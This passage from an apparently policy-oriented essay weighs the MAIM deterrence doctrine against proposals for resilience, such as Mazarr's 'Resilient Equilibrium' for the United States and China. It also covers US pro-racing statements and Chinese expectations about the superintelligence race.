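Some of MAIM's critics want states to make sabotage harder instead of threatening it. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch foreign progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its AI infrastructure. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. His alternative is closer to minimum deterrence because it is meant to preserve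 several ways of retaliating.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their data centres in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

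Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and to advance faster in some fields than in others, so no state would suddenly gain an advantage in everything. If he is right, a weaker side can give up the option of sabotage without much danger. But if one breakthrough turned out to be decisive, a side that had given up sabotage would have lost its best chance to stop the gap from opening.

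President Trump's public statements favour racing. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion article, reports that when a journalist asked him on 13 September whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". An executive order of November 2025 had compared the urgency of the national AI effort to that of the Manhattan Project.

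China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues. Mazarr writes that, in most accounts, Chinese experts do not expect to fall suddenly and dangerously behind. They see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

On this evidence, the United States does not appear to be holding back because it fears sabotage, and China does not appear to feel threatened enough to attempt it. Delaney's first premise is about what China will come to expect, so it may still prove right. Mazarr accepts that attitudes could change if either government suddenly faced the prospect of strategic defeat.
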